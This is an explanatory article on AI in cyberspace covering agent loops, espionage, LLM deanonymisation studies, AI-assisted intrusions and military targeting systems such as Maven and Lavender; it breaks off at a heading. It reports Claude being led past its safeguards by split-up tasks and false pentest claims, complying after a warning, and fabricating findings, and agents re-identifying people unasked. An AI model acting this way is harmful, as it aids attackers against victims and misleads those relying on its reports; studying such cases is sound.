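# AI in Cyberspace: Retrieving, Analysing and Spreading Information, and Cyber Warfare

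## Cyberspace, AI agents and four kinds of action

Cyberspace consists of the world's computer networks, the software and data on them, and the accounts through which people and programs act there. It includes the internet, networks separate from it, and the computers inside aircraft, pumps and power stations. States have spied on and attacked one another through cyberspace for decades. Until recently, people did nearly all the work that required judgement, such as picking a target, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. AI systems can now do much of this work. They search for information, analyse it, write and spread messages, and break into networks or defend them.

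### Three layers

Armed forces usually describe cyberspace in layers. The 2018 edition of *JP 3-12*, the US armed forces' joint doctrine for cyberspace operations, has three.

The physical layer is equipment such as computers, cables, radio masts, home routers and the satellite dishes at field headquarters. Every piece is in some country and has an owner, so a planner asking whose law applies starts with this layer.

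The logical layer consists of software, data and the connections between them as represented in software. A customer reaches an online shop at a single address even if copies of the shop run on servers in several countries. SIPRNET, which US forces use for information classified as secret, has many separate segments and is one network only at the logical layer. A planner may know a target's exact location in the logical layer without knowing which building it is in.

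The third layer consists of accounts and identities, which US doctrine calls "cyber-personas". One person may have both a work and a private email address, and several colleagues may share one mailbox. A military example is a supply sergeant's log-in to a parts-ordering system. This layer makes attribution hard. Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation and which state, if any, is responsible for it, and an account name alone is not enough to establish either.

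The UK Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Primer* uses six layers instead. The main practical difference is that the British model also includes the person behind an account and the social groups that person belongs to, which helps when an operation aims to change someone's mind. Three layers are enough for most other purposes, though operations cross between them. For example, an intruder steals a password and uses it to change a program, which then stops a pump. Computers that control physical equipment like this are called operational technology.

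### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans, uses software tools, reads the results and chooses its next step. The model is usually a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, describe the working of most agents as a recurring loop. A harmless office task shows how it goes:

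1. **Goal.** A manager types: "Find every server we own that still runs the old mail program, and list them."
2. **Plan.** The model writes itself a short plan: fetch the inventory of servers, check the software on each, write the list.
3. **Tool call.** The model writes a request to open the inventory. It can only produce text, so an ordinary program wrapped around it reads the request and carries it out.
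4. **Result.** The wrapper passes the output back to the model as more text. The inventory shows 31 servers, but a note at the bottom mentions 40.
5. **Next step.** The model compares the result with the goal. Nine servers are missing, so its next request is a search of the network for them, which nobody had written into the plan.
6. **Memory.** The wrapper saves notes on what the agent has checked so far, because a long job soon produces more text than the model can take in at once.

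The agent then repeats the loop from the third step until it completes the list or reaches a limit on time or money. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that an agent can chain dozens of actions this way without human input.

A script, or fixed list of commands, would have checked 31 servers and stopped. A chatbot would have explained how to look for old mail programs and left the search to the manager. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) puts such differences on a scale. A level 0 system gives a single answer to a single request, a level 2 system uses tools in a preset order, and a level 4 system plans, acts and learns continuously. The agent in the example sits at about level 3. The levels are descriptions, not measurements, and the same model can appear at several of them, depending largely on which tools and log-ins its owner gives it and how often a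 person has to approve a step. Larger jobs may use several agents, with one handing out subtasks and the others carrying them out and sharing their notes.

Agents also add large numbers of accounts to the account layer. Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, only 17,000 people were behind these accounts, with an average of nearly ninety agents each. Actions on such a network are harder to trace to a human being because so many accounts have no separate person behind them.

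### One operation, four kinds of action

AI systems take four kinds of action in cyberspace. Information retrieval is finding and collecting data, either from open sources or from networks entered without permission. Analysis turns that data into findings, warnings or recommendations that someone acts on. Dissemination is producing messages and spreading them to an audience. The fourth kind is attacking and defending networks.

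An invented example can illustrate all four kinds of action. Suppose a state wants to slow down a rival's main container port, and targets the logistics firm whose booking system schedules lorries to collect their loads.

The operation begins with retrieval. An agent gathers what the firm has published: job adverts that mention its software, tender documents and ship timetables. A person or an agent then enters the firm's network and copies six months of bookings. This is cyber espionage, which means entering a network to copy information without damaging it.

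Six months of bookings are of little use until someone analyses them. The analysis shows that Mondays are busiest, that the whole system depends on one database, and that the rival's army sends vehicles through the port every few weeks.

The next step is a cyber attack, which disrupts, alters or destroys data, systems or the things they control (lawyers use the word "attack" more narrowly). *JP 3-12* sorts the possible effects by how much function is lost and for how long. If the booking system runs at 40 per cent of its capacity, the attacker has degraded it. If it is down from Monday to Wednesday, the attacker has disrupted it, and if the database is permanently lost, the attacker has destroyed it. The attacker could also alter the records while everything appears to work, so that lorries turn up for containers that are still at sea. Doctrine calls this manipulation, and the firm may not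 notice it until a long queue of lorries has formed. Meanwhile, the firm's staff and software are trying to find the intruder and restore the system, which is the defensive half of the same kind of action.

On Monday afternoon a few hundred accounts start posting that the port's managers switched the system off themselves to hide a theft. This is dissemination. Since the audience cannot see who is behind the posts, it is also an influence operation, which is an organised effort to change what a target audience believes or does, usually while hiding its source.

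One agent could in principle do all of this, using the same loop with different tools for each part. The state could also have stopped after copying the bookings, and the firm would then have suffered a theft it might never have discovered.

### Why spying and preparing to attack look alike

The break-in at the port firm would follow the usual stages of an intrusion. During reconnaissance, the intruder learns about the organisation, its equipment and its staff. The intruder then gains a first foothold, often through a stolen password or a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what the owner did not allow. Next, the intruder spreads to machines and accounts with more authority, and only then acts on the target by copying files, changing them or shutting something down.

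A spy and a saboteur do much the same things before they act on the target. Buchanan explains in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that a state that wants to do serious, well-aimed damage usually has to get into the target system long beforehand, study it and build its tools to fit. So an intruder who is found mapping the port's network on a Friday may be after the bookings, or may be preparing an attack for Monday. Buchanan adds that states also break into foreign networks for defence, to learn what the other side is planning against them, which makes an intruder's purpose even harder for the victim to judge.

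US doctrine accounts for this ambiguity. *JP 3-12* uses one term, "cyberspace exploitation", for both gathering intelligence and quietly positioning tools for later use. It classifies US missions as offensive or defensive by the purpose of whoever ordered them, regardless of what the operators do. Because an adversary's purpose may be unknown, it uses the neutral term "malicious cyberspace activity" for adversary operations.

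Defenders still have to judge what intruders intend to do. The best-documented case involves Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to the Chinese state. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a 2024 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The group had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. It repeatedly stole log-in data, in one case probably from three central servers over four years, but otherwise did very little. In one confirmed case it had reached a control system and could have moved on to another. The US agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis.

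That is an inference from which targets the intruders chose and what they left alone. It seems a good one, since a water company has few secrets that would justify five years of waiting. But it is less clear-cut than it looks, because Mike Burgess, who heads the Australian security service ASIO, has said that Volt Typhoon and another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, both took part in stealing sensitive information. AAP's *Australia's top spy calls out China for sabotage threat* reports that Burgess described Salt Typhoon's intent as espionage and said the real danger was sabotage.

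In June 2026 Burgess described a similar judgement about state hackers inside an Australian infrastructure provider. The hackers were mapping the network and keeping their access to it, but had planted no "digital dynamite", as Burgess put it. According to Cyber Daily's *ASIO boss warns of active cyber threat to Aussie critical infrastructure* (2026), ASIO concluded from this activity that they were preparing for sabotage, although a spy might have done exactly the same.

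### Why military and civilian systems cannot be kept apart

In the invented case, the army's vehicles go through the same booking system as everyone else's freight. Real armed forces depend on civilian systems far more. *JP 3-12* lists commercial internet providers, cloud storage and applications, undersea cables, leased channels on foreign satellites and components from suppliers around the world. US commanders have no direct authority over most of these. AI models now belong on the list too, since defence ministries buy them from the same few companies that sell them to the public.

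Armed forces build some of their own systems to reduce their dependence on shared infrastructure. They keep classified networks separate and physically disconnect some systems altogether. Only physical disconnection removes the underlying link. Encryption and access controls limit who can get in, but the traffic may still run through the same cables as everyone else's. Even a disconnected computer contains chips and software that commercial suppliers made and delivered. *JP 3-12* treats full independence from foreign-owned products and services as infeasible, and counts quick access to commercial technology as an advantage that US forces want to keep. The British *Cyber Primer* calls the idea that military systems are out of reach of the public internet "increasingly false".

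Shared software links the two sides even where their networks are not physically connected. If a hospital and an air base run the same program, they have the same vulnerability, and a tool that exploits it will work on both. Once somebody discovers such a tool, others can copy it at almost no cost. This is one cause of spillover, which is harm to systems that an operation did not target.

Attackers exploit the overlap too. US doctrine calls the protected networks of the US and its partners "blue", the adversary's networks "red" and everything else "grey". A route from blue to red often runs through grey networks, on machines whose owners have no part in the conflict. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) describes an official warning that the state hacking group Volt Typhoon and others work through hijacked devices in homes and small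 offices. One such botnet, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide. A defender who blocks or disables the machine an attack seems to come from may therefore disconnect a household or small business that has no part in the attack.

### From the Morris worm to AI agents

Programs that act in networks without a human operator are older than the web. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. Within a day it had infected thousands of machines, about a tenth of those on the internet, at universities, medical research centres and military sites. The Morris worm overloaded these machines even though it contained no instruction to destroy anything. It copied itself far more often than Morris had intended, until they had no capacity left for other work. Within days DARPA,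 the US military's research agency, funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such incidents.

The worm followed fixed instructions, as did the software used in most cyberattacks over the next quarter of a century, with people making the decisions beforehand or remotely. Examples include Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and was discovered in 2010, and the 2015 attack that cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine.

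At DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, rival programs searched for vulnerabilities, repaired their own software and attacked each other's, all without human help. According to *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), these systems could handle only the file formats and types of flaw specified for the contest, and their methods did not carry over to the mix of software on a real network.

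Language models removed much of that restriction, because they have general knowledge of software and can write code for unforeseen situations. In a 2024 experiment that Dotterrer and colleagues cite, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of a set of known vulnerabilities when given the published descriptions. They did badly on zero-days, vulnerabilities for which the software's maker has issued no fix. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which the attackers used its model Claude to do most of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state group. By April 2026 the company was withholding a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

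As of December 2026, the strongest models can take over a simulated company network with serious security controls without human help. The UK AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models on its hardest simulated network, whose designers had deliberately left no way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Both models found a way in on every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The testers had switched off the safeguards that limit such use in the public versions, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

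## Information retrieval: open sources and breached networks

An intelligence service can learn a great deal about an organisation from company registers, job adverts, court files, satellite images and social media, which are open to anyone. Analysts call the collection and checking of such material open-source intelligence. To get private data, the service has to break into a network or buy what somebody else has stolen. AI systems now do much of the work in both cases.

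### Open-source collection, step by step

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a businessman under sanctions secretly owns a certain cargo ship. The investigator can't look this up in a register, so they first break the question into smaller ones that they can look up: which company owns the ship, who that company's directors are, and which other companies share its address. They then gather the records and save dated copies, because web pages change and disappear.

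Matching is usually the hardest part. The register lists a director called A. Petrov, and an Andrei Petrov posts holiday photographs from the ship's home port. The name is common, so the investigator looks for other details the two share, such as a birth date, a phone number or an old employer. Checking means looking for evidence against the match and finding out whether two sources that agree are independent or one copied the other. Finally, the investigator writes a summary that gives the source and certainty of each fact.

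An AI agent with a search tool can work through the same steps. A skilled investigator could do all of it too, so the main change is that examining each person or company takes less time and money. If an ownership question takes an analyst three days, an agency will ask it only about people it already suspects, but it can ask about everyone in the shipping business if each answer takes a few minutes and a few dollars.

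Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several cases of information gathering with AI that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that had once needed many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers ran thirteen collection agents on a schedule to download public US military and government pages, along with social media profiles. An Iran-linked user built a tool that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that AI made attackers' reconnaissance more efficient in the last quarter of 2025.

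Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and it sees only what people do with its own models. The cases show what a small office can now do, but they cannot be used to estimate how many such offices exist.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Many people write online under a pseudonym and rely on the difficulty of identifying them to stay anonymous. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measures how well that difficulty still protects them. Earlier researchers identified people by matching tables of data, most famously by comparing anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews, whereas language models can identify people from ordinary prose.

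The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages and so revealed their real names. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. The researchers then asked an agent with web search to identify each user from the summary. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

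Precision is the share of the system's identifications that are correct, here 90 per cent. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom the system names correctly, here 67 per cent. An attacker can often raise precision by keeping only the most confident matches, but this lowers recall.

A second experiment ran in the other direction. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users:

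1. A language model turned each user's posts into a short biography.
2. Another model converted each biography into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar biographies got similar numbers. For each LinkedIn profile, a search picked the 100 closest Hacker News users.
3. A cheap language model read those 100 biographies and chose the likeliest match, or none. A stronger model then compared the chosen pair in detail.
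4. The stronger model gave the match a confidence score, and the researchers discarded everything below a cut-off.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, adapted from the Netflix work | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then reading and comparison by language models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the gain at 99 per cent precision came from the reading and comparison. The search could get the right person into the top 100 but was poor at ranking that person first. Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 89,000 gave people little protection, reducing recall at 90 per cent precision only from 68 to 55 per cent. Writing less protected them more. In a separate test on film fans who posted in several Reddit communities, recall was 3 per cent for people who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and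 48 per cent for those who had mentioned ten or more.

The people in the Hacker News tests had published their own names, so they were probably less careful than somebody in hiding. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for this reason. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply to real cases, since a system that abstains when uncertain should not guess more wildly about a careful person.

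Even if that is right, precision also depends on how many of the accounts belong to anyone on the attacker's list. The researchers give a formula for this, which in simpler letters is:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner is on the list. T is the share of those accounts that the system names correctly, and M the share that it names wrongly. F is the share of all other accounts that it names anyway. If 100 of 10,000 accounts belong to people on the list, and T is 50 per cent, M is 2 per cent and F is 5 per cent, the system names 50 accounts correctly. It also wrongly names 2 of the 100 and 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 9 per cent of its names are correct.

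With a stricter cut-off, the researchers calculate that an attack could still name about 9 per cent of the people on the list at 90 per cent precision, even if only one account in 10,000 belonged to any of them. That figure is uncertain because it requires the system to wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the accounts that belong to nobody on the list, and the test included only 5,000 such accounts. Even if the system made no errors on those 5,000, the test could not show whether its error rate was one in a million or one in 10,000, at which more than nine names in ten would be wrong.

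*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested newer models on 822 synthetic interviews, each based on public facts about a real person. The five best set-ups named 47 to 48 per cent of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards. In the six best set-ups, 89 to 97 per cent of the names that the model marked as high-confidence were right. Without web search, three models could still name 15 to 28 per cent of the people from what they had learnt in training.

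Masking names, the usual protection for such texts, did little. Wen and Li used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews whose speakers at least one model had already identified. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85 per cent of them, because a job, a project and a span of years can together point to one person. Telling the models to protect privacy appeared more effective, cutting average accuracy from 75 to 22 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the cases where a model then withheld the name, it had already found the name during its search.

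Agents may also identify anonymous people without being asked. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes linked anonymous records to real people during harmless tasks. This makes re-identification hard to block. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can detect it reliably, since each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

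### Ordinary users, dissidents and soldiers

Most ordinary users were safe because nobody would spend a day identifying them. At a few dollars per person, a stalker or a fraudster might try. The risk grows with everything a person writes under one name, including posts from years ago.

Dissidents are probably harder to find than the people in these studies, because they are more careful. But a government can search more than the open web. Anthropic found two Iranian security units using its models. One claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year and to keep a database of identity records. The other had built a tool that linked phone numbers to identities, and a browser extension, disguised as a guide to prayer times, that harvested the identities of social media users. A security service may also tolerate low precision, since a false match harms the person wrongly named rather than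 the service.

Soldiers are often easy to identify because armed forces publish their names. An Iran-linked user had Claude help compile a roster of US naval personnel from the captions of public military photographs. The collection also included ship and aircraft transponder codes and searches for commercial satellite images, and the user wanted recommendations for targeting US naval forces. Identifying a sailor's private accounts could also reveal debts, family trouble or the date of the next port call.

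An adversary who wants a single informant can succeed even if a search misses most of the suitable people. In Syria, an operation that Anthropic links to the Chinese government searched messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups for people with money problems or relatives still in Xinjiang. It then offered some of its targets money for reports on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude drafted the messages to targets in Syrian dialect and translated the replies for the person running the operation, who knew no Arabic.

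### War crimes evidence and mass surveillance

Open-source collection can also help investigate crimes and warn of attacks. After a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, the investigative group Bellingcat used photographs and videos from social media to trace the launcher to a Russian brigade. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, relying heavily on execution videos posted online. Commercial satellite images showed Russian forces gathering near Ukraine before the invasion of February 2022. Wars now produce far more footage than people can watch, so software that can find the relevant parts is valuable for both purposes.

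AI companies depend on outside investigators. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks Russian mercenaries. The company notes that outside investigators and UN panels have long used public sources and recovered hardware to expose weapons programmes.

Critics of mass surveillance argue that a file on someone can do harm even if every fact in it was already public. Someone who posts about a march, a workplace and a child's school on different days has not agreed to let a security service combine those posts. In one case that supports this concern, a Chinese state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on activists abroad and asked it for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

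Where a search starts matters more here than the technique it uses. A war crimes investigator starts with a crime and examines the few people who may have committed it, while a security service looking for opponents may start with a whole population. Until recently, such a service didn't have enough analysts to examine everyone. Cheap AI removes that limit, leaving the law and AI companies' rules to restrain the service.

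Neither warrant requirements nor AI companies' rules are secure safeguards against surveillance. A consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, the part that writes a dossier on any phone number no longer requires a warrant. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished system stayed in use because it runs on local models. Governments can also put pressure on company rules. The US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude, and Csernatoni and Pawlak recount that Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance.

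### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

The best-known case of AI-assisted cyber espionage is the campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and blamed on a Chinese state group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

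The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work. It divided each operation into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job alone looked like routine technical work. Claude's training should have made it refuse to take part in an attack, but the operators claimed to work for security firms and to be testing their clients' defences.

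A person began each operation by naming a target. Claude then listed the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities, and wrote and tested an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In Anthropic's example, these steps took Claude one to four hours. A person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the break-in.

Once inside, Claude collected log-in data and worked out which systems each password opened. Against one technology company, the attackers had Claude search the databases and sort the results by intelligence value. A typical database theft took two to six hours of Claude's work and five to twenty minutes of a person's. Claude kept detailed notes so that one operator could take over from another. Anthropic saw signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams.

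Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It bases this on the number and pace of requests, which at times reached several operations per second, too fast for a person to have directed each one. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen log-ins, and the final choice of data to take and keep. These few decisions determined who was spied on and what the spies got, so the percentage is a poor measure of control.

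Claude often overstated its findings during the attacks and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as major discoveries. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned the accounts as it found them, and informed the authorities and affected organisations. When it published its account in November, some security specialists objected that outsiders could not check the evidence. The report names no victims and lists no indicators of compromise, the addresses and file fingerprints that would let other organisations look for the same intruders in their own networks. Readers therefore cannot verify the attribution to China or the number of successful break-ins.

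Other sceptics doubted that much of it was new, since hackers have automated their work for decades. According to the report itself, the attackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools such as network scanners and password crackers. Anthropic replies that the novelty lay in how the AI combined these tools and how little people had to do. Csernatoni and Pawlak take a middle position. They think the campaign shows how much more a few skilled people can now do, but not that anyone could do the same, since a capable state group ran it.

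Later events support Anthropic on this point. Its September 2026 report, which does list indicators for several cases, describes criminals and a lone activist working in similar ways. Anthropic defends releasing such models by arguing that defenders need the same abilities, and says its own investigators used Claude to go through the data from the campaign.

### PROMPTSTEAL

In the 2025 campaign, the AI ran the operation from outside the victims' networks. PROMPTSTEAL, a program that Russian hackers used against Ukraine that year, queries a language model from the infected computer. Ukraine's computer emergency team calls the program LAMEHUG, and MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, lists both names for it.

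CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) describes e-mails to Ukrainian executive bodies that seemed to come from a ministry official and carried an AI-powered program in a compressed attachment. The Hacker News (2025) reported that CERT-UA attributed the attack with medium confidence to APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian state.

PROMPTSTEAL is a data-stealing program that looks to the user like an image generator. It contains plain-language requests, which it sends to an open-source model on Hugging Face, a public site that hosts AI models. According to Google, the requests are for commands that gather information about the computer, and the program runs whatever the model returns. Ordinary data-stealing programs already contain the commands they will run.

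Since the commands are not in the file, a scanner that looks for known commands may miss them. But the program has to connect to the model, and a defender can notice or block that connection. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) treats such programs as the start of a new phase in the misuse of AI, though Google told Axios, for *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), that PROMPTSTEAL was still at an early stage.

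### Thefts from governments in 2026

A far larger theft took place in Mexico between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Intruders broke into at least nine government bodies and took 150 gigabytes of data containing 195 million citizen records, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026). Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so many people must appear more than once. The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026) reported that the stolen data included tax and voter information.

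These figures come from Gambit Security, an Israeli company that investigated the theft. The number of people involved is unclear. Expert Insights describes one hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group that used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. The attack also involved manual work, so it was less automated than the 2025 espionage campaign.

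State spies also steal information from breached networks. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and copied mail from at least eight, including a national prosecutor's office. The operator also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, along with registry data on more than half a million companies. Some of the collection was automated, with scheduled programs renewing stolen log-ins and emptying victims' cloud storage.

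Attackers can also make stolen records publicly searchable. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist breached at least 14 organisations while targeting European political parties, media and think tanks. Working alone, the activist used Claude to build a dark web site where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. The site combined the records the activist had stolen with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks, including national health numbers. It gave strangers the kind of cross-referencing that state analysts would otherwise do.

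### False matches, old records and invented findings

Search agents can harm uninvolved people by misidentifying someone. In Wen and Li's tests, a model sometimes chose the wrong person even when the right one was in its search results. In 82 per cent of those cases it named a specific, real-sounding alternative, which would link an interview to an unrelated person.

Old records cause similar trouble. A photograph caption that was accurate when written may place a sailor on a ship she left two years ago. A careful investigator would notice that a newer record disagrees and look into it, but an experiment by Wen and Li suggests that agents may not. When the researchers replaced true details in the interviews with false ones, average accuracy fell from 75 to 34 per cent. Several models noticed the contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors and kept their first choice. They were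 right in this case, because the researchers had planted the errors. Dismissing a contradiction in this way would mislead an agent if the record was out of date or belonged to someone else.

A page may also contain instructions planted to mislead any agent that reads it. A model can also invent a finding without being misled, as Claude did in the 2025 campaign. The spies in that campaign could quickly detect an invented password by trying it. The agency can't check a name attached to an anonymous account so easily, and may learn of its mistake only after it has questioned or arrested the wrong person.

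## Analysis: from collected data to military decisions

An army at war collects far more phone calls, drone video, computer logs and captured documents than its analysts can review. AI systems now translate and sort this material, link it to people and places, rank the results and recommend what to do. In most systems a person still makes the final decision, but relies on what the earlier steps kept and usually can't see what was discarded.

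### From an intercepted call to a recommended strike

In an invented example, an army is looking for rocket launchers near a town. A plumber phones a customer and says in a local dialect that the pipes will be at the warehouse on Thursday.

| Step | Takes in | Puts out | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Signals, images, logs, documents | Files with a time and place | The recording misses the first half of the call |
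| Translation and sorting | Files | Translated text with labels | "Pipes" becomes "tubes", and the call gets the label "weapons" |
| Linking | Labelled text, phone records, old reports | A profile of a person or place | A militia member had this phone number two years ago, so the call goes into his profile |
| Ranking | Profiles | An ordered list | The warehouse rises from 400th place to 6th |
| Recommendation | Top of the list, maps, available weapons | A proposed action | Strike the warehouse on Thursday |
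| Human decision | The recommendation and a summary | An order or a refusal | An officer sees a militia member, weapons and a date |

The ranking software works correctly, but it has only the label and the profile, not the recording. When the case reaches the officer, a bad translation and an old phone record look like two separate pieces of evidence. The officer could still catch the mistake by asking for the recording and the date of the phone record, if the system has kept them and there is time.

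Small error rates add up over a chain like this. If each of the five steps before the decision handles 95 per cent of items correctly, and the errors are unrelated, only about 77 per cent of items reach the officer without a mistake. Missed threats are harder to find than false alarms. If the software labels a real call about launchers "household", the call drops down the list and produces no recommendation for anyone to question.

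A poorly trained system could realistically mistake a harmless expression in a local dialect for something suspicious. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem about software from the company Primer, which is marketed as able to filter intercepted radio traffic, translate Russian speech and condense it into bullet points. The paper adds that a system for processing intelligence can make exactly the same mistake as one that proposes targets, but a mistake in proposing targets is closer to killing someone.

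### Maven and other systems in use

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017 to automatically recognise and classify targets in battlefield data, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. Maven now combines data from many sources on a digital map, and Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026) describes it as a platform that analyses battlefield data and identifies targets. Every US combatant command, the highest level of operational headquarters, was using it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

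Use of Maven has grown quickly, according to official statements. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo, obtained by DefenseScoop (2026), that made Maven a program of record, which gives it stable funding. A senior Pentagon official said at a conference that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October, the Marine Corps made Maven available to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

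Officials also credit Maven with speed. The AI chief told the same conference that it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the US-Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Before that war, a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

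None of these figures measures how many of the targets were correct. Journalist Namir Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) examined early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Maven didn't necessarily cause the rise in deaths, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed. But the finding counts against claims that AI had already made strikes safer.

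Ukraine has used another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, including during the liberation of Kherson in 2022. In Gaza, Israel has used the Gospel system to look for buildings and other structures to strike, and the Lavender system to give people a risk score based on their phone calls, message records, social media connections and changes of address.

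Most public information about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, and the main dispute is over how carefully people checked its output. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report in the Israeli magazine *+972* that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. Israel says that a person must approve every strike, and has compared its software to a spreadsheet. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They interpret later reporting to mean that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, replacing the software would do little to protect civilians unless commanders also accepted less uncertainty.

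Language models, a newer addition, can summarise intercepts, draft reports and answer an analyst's questions in plain English. News reports in March 2026 said that Maven relied on Anthropic's Claude, although the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Secrecy makes such models expensive to adapt, since the Pentagon can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. It has asked Congress to fund government-owned centres.

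US Cyber Command, which runs the US armed forces' operations in cyberspace, requested $5 million for AI in cyber operations for the 2026 financial year and $138 million for 2027. The command argues in its budget documents that operators need AI to process large volumes of data and respond faster than people can alone. Matishak (2026) reports in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* that the work is scattered. One official told Matishak that everyone at the command was "doing their own 'home brew' thing".

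### Why most alarms can be false

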